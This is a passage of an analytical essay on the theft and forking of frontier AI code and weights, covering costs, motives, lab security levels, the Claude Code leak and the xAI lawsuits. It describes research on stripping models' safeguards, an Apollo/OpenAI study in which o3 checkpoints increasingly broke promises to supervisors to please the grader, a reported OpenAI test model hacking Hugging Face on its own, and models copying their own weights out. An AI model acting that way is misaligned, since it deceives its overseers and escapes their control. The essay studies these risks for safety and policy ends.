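Ord wrote more cautiously in October 2025 that the shift would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He also pointed out that some misuse might become easier. A thief who wants help with one weapon doesn't need thousands of agents and can use a lot of computation on a few questions. Extra computation can also make up for a weaker model. Ord estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference computation might perform like one trained with 10^27, although current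 techniques often stop helping before that point. A thief with a narrow purpose might therefore need only a weaker model that is easier to get.

The main reply is that high running costs don't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. In one example, a model in April 2025 needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, and although its tokens cost more, the total cost was about a third as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found the same five- to tenfold yearly fall across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics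 and software engineering.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to the way Ord measures the burden. Bigger tasks take more computation, just as they take a person more time, so the cost of that computation should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. A stolen model that did a month of an expert's work for $500 of computation would be a bargain even for a poor rival.

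I think falling prices are a good reply to Ord's general worry about cost, but help a thief less than they seem to. Much of the fall comes from newer models that are smaller or reason more briefly, and a thief's copy doesn't change. Better chips and serving software would make the copy cheaper to run. To get the rest of the saving, the thief would have to distil the copy into a smaller model, which should be fairly easy because having the weights lets it see the copy's full probabilities and reasoning. But by the time prices have fallen far enough for a poor rival to afford to run the copy, it may be able to download an open model that is just as good. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

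### Who would still want to steal weights

Banerjee lists seven possible reasons for stealing weights and thinks two of them, selling public access and learning the developer's methods, mostly fail. Open models trail the best released models by only four to eight months, which weakens several of the other reasons.

Selling public access to a stolen model makes the least sense. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match the original developer's prices, unless the stolen model was unreleased and better value than anything on sale. A company that wants a strong model for its own product can build on an open one, as Cursor did with Kimi, and would risk exposure if it sold a stolen one. Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, but a developer soon found the model's name in an internal identifier. Banerjee suggests that a laboratory could train its model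 to respond to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected of running a stolen copy.

Selling the weights privately to a state is more plausible, and Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay more than $100 million. He doubts they are worth that much, since the buyer could wait a few months and download a similar model for free. A model that isn't public might be worth that price. Banerjee thinks an activist might release stolen weights on principle, but a state probably wouldn't. Such a release would come only a few months before open developers released a similar model anyway.

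A thief can train away a stolen model's safeguards, but anyone can do the same to an open model, so stealing a model for misuse is worthwhile only if it has a harmful ability that open models don't have yet. An attacker who needs a slightly better hacking tool can wait for open models to catch up, but waiting doesn't work for one who plans to use an ability before defenders have prepared for it.

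Early access to an unreleased model is still a strong motive for theft, because the lag of four to eight months applies only to released models. Banerjee imagines an internal system that makes AI research five times as fast. If all of a rival's research sped up that much, six months with the stolen model would produce what would otherwise take two and a half years. Experiments would still need chips, so the gain would go mainly to states and large companies. They are also the rivals best able to use a copied codebase, and the weights of a near-complete AGI would be worth far more to them than a model already released.

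The remaining thief Banerjee considers is the model itself, which might copy its own weights to computers its developer doesn't monitor. This risk doesn't depend on how good open models are. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own in the summer of 2026. Hacking another company isn't the same as escaping with one's own weights, but it takes some of the same skills. An escaped copy of the illustrative model would also need hardware to run on, and renting 25 H100s costs $50 an hour.

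## Whether the new owner can steer the copy

A rival with a working copy still has to make it pursue the rival's own aims. The model's tendencies to pursue some goals and refuse some requests form during training, and no file in the codebase lists them. Whoever trains the model can influence these tendencies in several ways.

A model's knowledge and many of its habits come from its training data, and the reward signals in post-training strengthen some of those habits over others. Many developers also write a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Staff turn the document into worked examples and grading criteria for training the model. The people who run the model also give it instructions in plain language. These instructions are the easiest part to change, but the model follows them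 only as far as its training has taught it to.

A code-only fork starts from random weights, so it inherits none of the original's restraint. If the original refuses to help with a break-in, the refusal is in weights that the rival doesn't have. But the rival has the programs that trained the original to refuse, and it can run them unchanged, alter them or leave them out.

The safety training stages may be easy to leave out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers trained one copy of the base model for ability and another for safety, each in its own series of stages. They then used both copies as teachers for the final model. Anyone with a codebase organised like this could train only the first copy.

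The new owner's treatment of the safety stages will depend on its plans. A company selling to the public would probably keep them. A government might keep the machinery but write a specification that puts its own officials first, and a criminal group could drop the stages entirely. Even a well-meaning owner might skip them to save time if the copy lacked the example sets and reward models those stages need. A code-only fork is therefore likely to be less restrained than the original, even if nobody intends harm.

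### How long safeguards last in stolen weights

Finished weights come with the original developer's safeguards, which a thief would have to train away before misusing the model. Open-weight models are good evidence of how hard this is, because anyone can test them.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and five were versions that other researchers had hardened. They scored how fully each model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a result only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Under the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including the hardened ones.

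Defences also tend to look better in their inventors' tests than in outsiders'. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), inventors often report that a safeguard survives hostile training on thousands of examples or more. When outsiders test the same kinds of safeguard, the best last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights to a small batch of examples. The paper adds that even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

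Those costs are for small models. Retraining the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI to the risks of releasing weights. A rival able to run a stolen near-AGI system probably has both. If it then shared the altered copy, people with neither could use it. Tse and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards, so an owner that only wants to adapt a stolen model to its business might weaken them without noticing.

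In July 2026 the CTC at West Point, a counter-terrorism research centre, cautioned that large models often lose some performance when their refusals are removed. Removing refusals also doesn't give a model knowledge it never had. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. The team had OpenAI's own training software, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so few thieves could have done better at the time. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and the same exercise today could have a more worrying result.

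### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main collection because they contained terms linked to hazardous biology. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones in other subjects.

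The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use such information when testers supplied it, as a search tool might. Another kind of safeguard helped with that problem, though no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. The tests used public questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and being able to answer them falls far short of being able to make a weapon.

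There is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

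*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second layer of protection to filtering, again with medicine as the substitute. Throughout pre-training, short bursts of training made the model worse at medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, undoing both layers took 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone, but still only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the model's pre-training tokens. After this retraining, the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, though it remained worse at medical questions than a model with filtering alone.

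Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rescaled some of the same models' weights, which took little compute and left every answer unchanged. After this change, the filtered model learned the material in retraining about as well as the unfiltered one. When they altered the unfiltered model instead, it learned more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining.

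That conclusion seems too strong. They ran only 293 steps, with three repeats, and on questions left out of the retraining the altered filtered model scored 54%, against 60% for the ordinary unfiltered one. But they do show that slow relearning in one test doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow with a different approach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) similarly found that filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable, in specialised models that work with proteins.

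Filtering matters only if the rival takes the weights as well as the code. A rival with only the code chooses its own training data and can leave the filter off. A well-funded rival with the weights could retrain them for much longer than any of these researchers did, since the 10,000-step test took about 17 hours on two chips. Finding suitable text might be more of an obstacle, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of one.

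Some abilities are also poor candidates for filtering. Defenders need much of the same knowledge as hackers, and a model built to do AI research has to know how to do it. Hacking and AI research are two of the abilities a rival would most want from a near-complete AGI.

### Pleasing the grader instead of the owner

Removing the original developer's restraint doesn't make the copy obey its new owner. In reinforcement learning, a model can score well by doing what its developer intended or by working out what the grader checks and doing that. If the grader rewards what the developer intended, both produce the same behaviour, so the developer cannot tell them apart by watching the model.

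Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other read the reverse. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so neither copy had an example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same test and calculated

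gap = rate of dishonesty if the grader wants completion − rate of dishonesty if the grader wants honesty

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the leaders.

The researchers tested checkpoints of o3 from a training run aimed only at improving its abilities, without safety training. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work.

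| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader wants completion | Broke the promise, grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The pattern was the same in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report. The team also ran 14 programming tests in which the grader and another authority disagreed only about style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the model chose the grader's style more often as training went on, while its choices between users, leaders and European law changed little.

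Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks sided with the grader even more. In one of the style tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for a cheating version of Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, so the figures don't describe the released version. They may describe a fork better, because a rival that ran the stolen reinforcement learning code and skipped the safety stages would be training a model like the earlier version.

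Its owner could still get a lot of use out of it. A model that works for approval is easy to direct as long as the grader can tell good work from bad, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. If the owner asks for something hard to check, such as a new theory or a long-term plan, the model might produce work that merely looks convincing. The graders in the stolen code also reflect what the original developer wanted, so a rival with a different purpose would have to build its own, and any mistake in the new graders could teach the model to aim for the wrong thing.

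### Misuse and accidents

Better steering makes a loss of control less likely, in which the copy does something its owner didn't want and can't stop. But it also makes deliberate misuse easier, because the owner can steer the copy towards a harmful aim. Stolen safety code could therefore help a malicious owner, since much of what makes a model reliable for its developer would also make it reliable for a criminal.

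A hurried owner is more likely to have an accident. Its staff didn't write the code and may not know why a particular check is there. Evaluation is one of the easiest stages to cut, since skipping it doesn't change the model's test scores. Even OpenAI, with its own code and experienced staff, had a model hack another company during testing.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases the risk. Leaving it out is reasonable for a model whose developer tested it before release, but less so for a fork that somebody has trained from scratch to catch up, perhaps without the safety stages.

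An owner might notice early that it has poor control of the copy and hold it back, if only because an unreliable system is bad for business. But a model that seeks its grader's approval will tend to do well on the tests its owner uses to decide whether it is ready. An owner that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will also be under pressure to trust the results.

### How capable a fork must be to do harm

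The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel favours open networks and expects them to outpace their forks, but he concedes that a fork far behind the original might still do enormous harm. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he asks what would happen if an AGI a tenth as generally intelligent as the main network were enough for a small group to build a biological weapon that killed most of humanity.

His worry assumes that the harm requires a fixed level of ability, which the fork can reach however far ahead the leader is, and that the leader's extra ability can't prevent the harm. Goertzel thinks the second assumption may hold for biology, because "the fastest immune response cannot un-release a pathogen". The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, as there is no accepted scale for measuring one mind's general intelligence as a fraction of another's.

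Besides knowledge, a group planning such an attack would need materials, equipment, practical laboratory skill and enough time without being caught. Suppose its chances of acquiring the knowledge, getting the materials, completing the laboratory work and avoiding detection were each one in ten, and independent. Its chance of success would be one in 10,000. An AI that supplied all the knowledge would raise that to one in 1,000. If the AI also raised the chance of completing the laboratory work to one in two, the group's chance of success would be one in 200.

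These numbers are invented, but they show why practical help matters more than a model's score on a biology quiz, and why a small chance for each group isn't very comforting if a fork spreads to many groups.

History offers some evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempted biological attacks caused no known deaths, and it turned to a chemical weapon for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. A capable AI might have helped the cult with some of its mistakes, so the case is weaker evidence about future attempts.

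Different attackers also lack different things. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. A state already has laboratories and experts, so a mediocre fork would add little. A lone attacker might have almost nothing except the fork. The fork would probably be most useful to a group that had money and some training but lacked a few kinds of expertise.

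Such a group might not need a fork, because open models would probably pass a threshold as low as a tenth of the original's ability. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes the related point that the strongest safeguards are in a handful of closed models, which helps little if equally capable open models answer freely. A fork, like stolen weights, adds to the danger mainly when it can do something harmful that open models can't do yet.

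Goertzel's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. A weak fork could still cause a catastrophe even if the original project is far ahead, but the fork alone doesn't make one likely, because defences outside the AI system, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA, can still stop an attacker whose model is good enough for the attack.

The lead matters much more when the owner wants to beat the original developer or its customers.

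| Owner's aim | Does the leader's progress get in the way? | Can the owner check the copy's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Break into computers with outdated software | Only if it helps their owners update in time | Easily |
| Build a biological weapon | Little, unless it improves detection or treatment | Only slowly and at great risk |
| Sell a competing product | Yes, unless the copy is much cheaper | Partly, through tests and customers |
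| Overtake the leader in AI research | Yes, directly | Partly, through expensive experiments |

The owner would also need the most control over its copy if it wanted to overtake the leader. The copy would have to do months of research whose quality nobody can judge quickly, and a model that had learned to please its grader could waste a lot of scarce computing time on results that only looked good. The original developer may have the same problem with its own model but is better placed to notice it.

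## How well secrecy protects code and methods

A developer's first defence against a fork is to keep its codebase secret, along with the methods the code contains. The most detailed account of what that would take is RAND's study of algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. They examine what security a laboratory would need to protect a particular method from a particular kind of attacker, but take no position on which methods it should hide.

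Their evidence comes mainly from 20 experts. Ten met for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten sent written answers. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to see where the defences were too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for past cases of espionage and theft.

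The study's recommendations rest on expert judgement and were not tested with trial attacks. Nearly all the participants specialised in security, and only one was there as an expert in AI research. The study is therefore a better guide to how secrets get out than to how much protecting them would slow research.

### Why methods are hard to hide

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks, including its size and how many people need it for their work. A person can pass on a new tuning trick in a sentence or two but cannot memorise a whole training pipeline. Engineers have to know a training method to apply it, and each of them could leak it.

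A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so a thief could get it by copying files, stealing a laptop or talking to one of them. Outsiders can also infer some insights from the product. OpenAI could hide how it trained o1, but it could hardly sell the model without revealing that longer reasoning gave better answers.

Size protects a codebase less than this list might suggest. Half a million lines of code, at about 40 characters a line, take up 20 megabytes, no more than a short video. The 2-terabyte set of weights in the earlier example is 100,000 times as large. A laboratory has a fair chance of noticing someone copying the weights, but copying the code could pass for ordinary network traffic.

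An insight's value to a thief depends partly on whether it works on different systems and how long it will be before somebody else discovers it. The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. The workshop participants pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through a conversation at a party.

The study lists 44 ways to obtain an insight, in nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on a laboratory's machines, use stolen passwords, break the system that controls access, or bypass it. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI software, recruit or deceive staff, intercept data and conversations, enter buildings, or compromise a supplier. Most of the 44 also appear in RAND's earlier report on protecting weights. The study adds six, mainly because people can communicate an insight without moving a file.

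Participants worried most about people, including honest employees who say too much at a conference. They also thought that even an amateur could carry out several of the attacks, because these exploit the laboratory's own mistakes, such as a badly configured server or an exposed password. A laboratory could buy expensive defences against foreign intelligence services and still lose its code through such a mistake.

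### Five levels of security

The researchers define five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. A laboratory at any level also needs all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | Help from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encryption, software that detects intruders | None |
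| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, proper exit procedures for leavers | None |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff and outgoing data, no personal devices or removable drives | Probably none |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Separate encryption for each compartment, networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, travel rules, searches on leaving | Likely for some measures |
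| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | Isolated buildings, government-vetted staff, no remote work, perhaps housing on site | Very likely |

Many leading laboratories may already have most of the measures in levels 1 and 2. Level 3 roughly matches what defence contractors do, and its restrictions start to affect daily work. It is also the first level designed to address insiders like Linwei Ding. Monitoring outgoing data might have caught an engineer uploading confidential pages to a personal account, although a determined insider could still photograph or memorise what was on a screen.

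At levels 4 and 5, the laboratory would need suppliers it could check independently and special buildings, which can take years to construct and get approved. Although a company can screen its own staff, only a government can issue security clearances. The researchers think some of these measures may be impossible without government help, and advise any laboratory that might need them to start planning early.

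The researchers define level 5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Even a developer that did everything on the list could still lose its code to a determined state.

### Compartments and research speed

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets among groups of staff so that no one has all of them. A laboratory might separate model design from data preparation, or finished methods from plans for the next ones. A thief who recruits one employee or breaks into one account then gets only some of the secrets. These may be of little use to a rival that wants to fork the whole project, though they could still include a technique worth copying.

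Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined laboratory that has a secret training recipe. Dr. Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how the recipe performs with different mixtures of data in order to decide which data to collect next.

With no protection, Chen messages a colleague, who pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, her manager contacts the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the teams' work has code names, and someone authorised to see the recipe writes a summary without its technical details. Monitoring software logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

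At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An office whose staff cannot see technical material forwards her question. Two researchers then write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive with two people present.

The study does not estimate how much delay this would cause. Suppose an answer that takes ten minutes today takes three working days under strict rules. A project that needed 20 such answers, each depending on the last, would take about three months longer, while a project that needed only one would take about three days longer. A laboratory can therefore limit the delay by separating teams that seldom need to talk, but this is hard in AI research because a change in the data can alter which training method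 works best. The rules also prevent Chen from catching mistakes in a recipe she has never seen.

Participants generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong protection would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular laboratory's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

AI agents also make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal one team's work to another, and an attacker who took control of it would have the same access. At level 4, laboratories may not use assistants that run on outside systems. The leading developers could use their own models instead, but would still have to restrict what each agent could read. That might reduce the research speed they now get from agents.

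### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026, when it released an update that included a file meant for its own developers. Companies usually compress a program's code before release, which makes it hard to read. The file let anyone recover the readable version, about 512,000 lines. A security researcher posted about it on X the same day, and programmers began copying the code to GitHub, the main website for sharing software.

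Anthropic said the leak came from human error in packaging the release, not a break-in, and exposed no customer data or credentials. The files contained no model weights, but they showed features that Anthropic had built and not yet switched on, which gave competitors an early look at its plans.

Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This U.S. law protects a website from liability for material its users post if the site removes it when the copyright owner complains. TechCrunch reported that GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, including some legitimate copies of material Anthropic had published deliberately. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said this was an accident. Anthropic narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 of its forks, but 40,000 forks had already been counted, and no notice to GitHub could remove the copies on people's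 own computers.

Some developers were already rewriting the program. One of them, Sigrid Jin, used AI coding tools to produce a version in Python within a day of the leak, and later one in Rust. The Python version quickly became one of the most popular new projects on GitHub. The Wall Street Journal reported that a programmer behind one such rewrite wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

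The leak shows how little time a developer has to react once code is public, but it is an imperfect guide to how a near-complete AGI codebase might get out. Claude Code was already on customers' computers in compressed form, and a single wrong file in the package exposed it. Developers don't package training code for customers, so someone would have to copy it from inside the company, as xAI says one of its engineers did.

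### xAI's two lawsuits

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a confidentiality agreement, violating California's computer-access law, and committing fraud. xAI alleges that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal account. It also alleges that he confessed in two meetings and a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

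Five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to give up control of his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

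In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. Eight people had left xAI within a short period, most of them for OpenAI, and xAI alleged that a second engineer had copied source code. OpenAI replied that this engineer had deleted the files before joining.

Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. Lin found that they would not. The complaint described what xAI's former employees did, but it alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or that the employees had used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets" is not enough.

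Lin gave xAI three weeks to file a better complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but Lin refused, saying it should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint relied partly on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that complaint too on 15 June. She reasoned that asking a candidate about past work is routine in hiring, and that treating it as encouragement to steal would expose almost any employer to a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that this dismissal was final because she thought another attempt would be "futile".

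Neither ruling decided whether Li took the code, and neither ended the separate suit against him. When Lin dismissed the first complaint against OpenAI, she wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees". The rulings reported in the suit against Li are interim. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* reports that the FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and that federal prosecutors were investigating him. Li argued that answering xAI's questions could help those prosecutors. On 9 September 2025 Lin ruled that he must sit for questioning but could refuse individual questions under his constitutional right against self-incrimination. She scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting order for 2 December 2025.

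xAI says it had protected its code well. By its account, only a small group could see the code for its Grok models, and the company monitored unusual downloads and made leavers certify that they had returned everything. If its allegations about Li are true, those measures did not stop one trusted engineer from taking the lot.

### What the law can do once code is out

Courts can act quickly against a named person within their jurisdiction. The order against Li kept him out of his new job at OpenAI and froze his accounts within a week, which may have protected xAI better than years of litigation would have. But Beck Reed Riden points out that the order also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Since Li never started work there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used anything he brought.

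California law makes such claims harder still. In some other states, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets because the new job is so similar to the old one. California rejects that argument because it would let employers stop people from changing jobs. Many leading AI developers are based there, so the rule protects staff who move between them, taking what they remember with them.

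A criminal case can do more to deter a thief. Under federal law, each count of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, and a conviction can help the victim in a civil suit. These remedies are of little use against hackers working for a foreign state, who are unlikely ever to appear in a U.S. court.

#### After code becomes public

Publishing code, even by mistake, takes away most of a company's trade-secret protection. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that a trade secret must be valuable because others do not generally know it, and that its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Weights and training methods easily qualify while they stay private. U.S. law can hold someone liable for knowingly using a secret that reached them by accident, but this is hard to enforce when thousands of strangers have the file.

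Copyright lasts after publication, which is why Anthropic used it. But it covers only the code as written and leaves anyone free to use the methods the code describes. It may also be weak for code that AI wrote, because the U.S. Copyright Office protects only what a human author contributed. Cherny said in December 2025 that Claude had written every line he added to Claude Code in the previous month. Someone who contested a takedown could ask which parts a person had written, and GitHub would normally restore the material unless the owner went to court.

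AI tools also make it easier to reproduce a program without copying its code. Programmers have long used a "clean room", in which one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from the description. The second team's work is usually lawful because it copies only the original program's function. The process used to take months, but an AI tool can now do much of it in hours.

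U.S. law gives copyright owners control over translations, including line-by-line translations of code into another programming language. The law is less clear when one AI model reads the original code, writes a description of it and then builds a new version from that description. Whatever the courts decide, a developer would have to find and challenge each rewrite separately, while anyone with a coding agent could produce another.

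#### Proving that a rival used the code

If a competitor trains a model with stolen code and releases only the finished model, the original developer would have to show that the code helped to make it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden thinks this may be the hardest part of such a case. Developers cannot fully explain how their own models work, so an outsider has little chance of tracing an ability back to a stolen file.

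A company that used stolen training code would probably have evidence of it outside the model itself, such as copies in its repositories, records of training runs and messages between engineers. The code's owner could ask for all of these in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. But the judge may dismiss the case before then if the owner cannot already point to signs that the rival used the code.

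Courts have accepted indirect evidence of copying in other software cases. In one dispute, a competitor's design program had the same odd bugs as the original. In another, the self-driving-car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking source code to a new firm. The new firm demonstrated advanced driving just ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The firm had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the car's roof, where WeRide's code would have needed it. The judge found this persuasive enough to grant an injunction before trial.

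An AI developer would struggle to prove that a rival had stolen its code. Open-weight developers already catch up with released models, probably faster than a rival could train a copy from stolen code, so fast progress is weak evidence of theft. Bugs that the two codebases share are also hard to find when the training program stays on the rival's servers, and a coding agent can rewrite the program to remove them. The best chance of proof may be a report from one of the rival's employees.

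### How much should a laboratory lock down?

Because the law does little once methods have spread, some people want laboratories to accept much stricter security. The best-known case for this is Situational Awareness, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that securing methods was already urgent, years before securing weights would be, because laboratories were discovering the techniques that would lead to AGI.

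His best argument is that it makes little sense for the United States to keep advanced chips from China while letting methods leak. The United States accepts large costs to restrict the chips, which he guesses may make computing three times as expensive in China. But he estimates that better methods improve efficiency by about the same factor every year. At that rate, two years of methods known only to American laboratories would be worth as much as ten times the chips.

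Aschenbrenner thinks laboratories can defend their secrets because perhaps only dozens of people at each one need the full details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He admits that tighter security might slow a laboratory by, say, 10%, and that no company wants to slow down alone. But he argues that if every American laboratory tightened its security, the country would keep 90% of its progress as a lead instead of letting rivals steal all of it. Against the most determined states, he thinks laboratories would need something close to a government project.

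In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues against the view that protecting AI from a state is hopeless or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He worries about theft and wants strong protection for weights. He is less alarmed about methods because he thinks a method is useful only to someone who has the chips to run it and can use it to make or improve a set of weights. A laboratory that lost a method but kept its best weights would still have the better model, at least for a while.

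He suspects that protecting most methods would hinder research too much, since anyone can remember a method and pass it on in a sentence or two. Compartments would leave fewer people working on each problem. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend, and so could destroy the lead it was meant to protect. RAND's level 5 requires staff with access to the most sensitive methods to have clearances from a single country, or equivalent vetting, so this objection is serious for the strictest measures but weaker for level 3.

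The arithmetic used earlier for a fork's lag also helps to compare the two positions. If a thief can use a method as soon as it gets it, a laboratory's lead over the thief is the laboratory's yearly progress multiplied by the thief's delay in years. Suppose a laboratory gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as the leaders recently did. For illustration, suppose also that a thief gets the laboratory's methods after two months, and that strict security would lengthen this delay to eight months.

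| Security | Lead over the thief | Ground lost in a year to a competitor with no slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, no slowdown | 2.3 points | None |
| Strict, 10% slowdown | 8.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Strict, 50% slowdown | 4.7 points | 7 points |

Strict security increases a laboratory's lead over a thief even if it halves the speed of research. But after a year at half speed, the laboratory would have fallen almost as far behind an ordinary competitor as GPT-5 was behind GPT-5.5. Brundage gives a 50% slowdown as an example of one no company could accept. So Aschenbrenner is right that laboratories would protect more if they all had to, as is Brundage that a company acting alone will protect much less.

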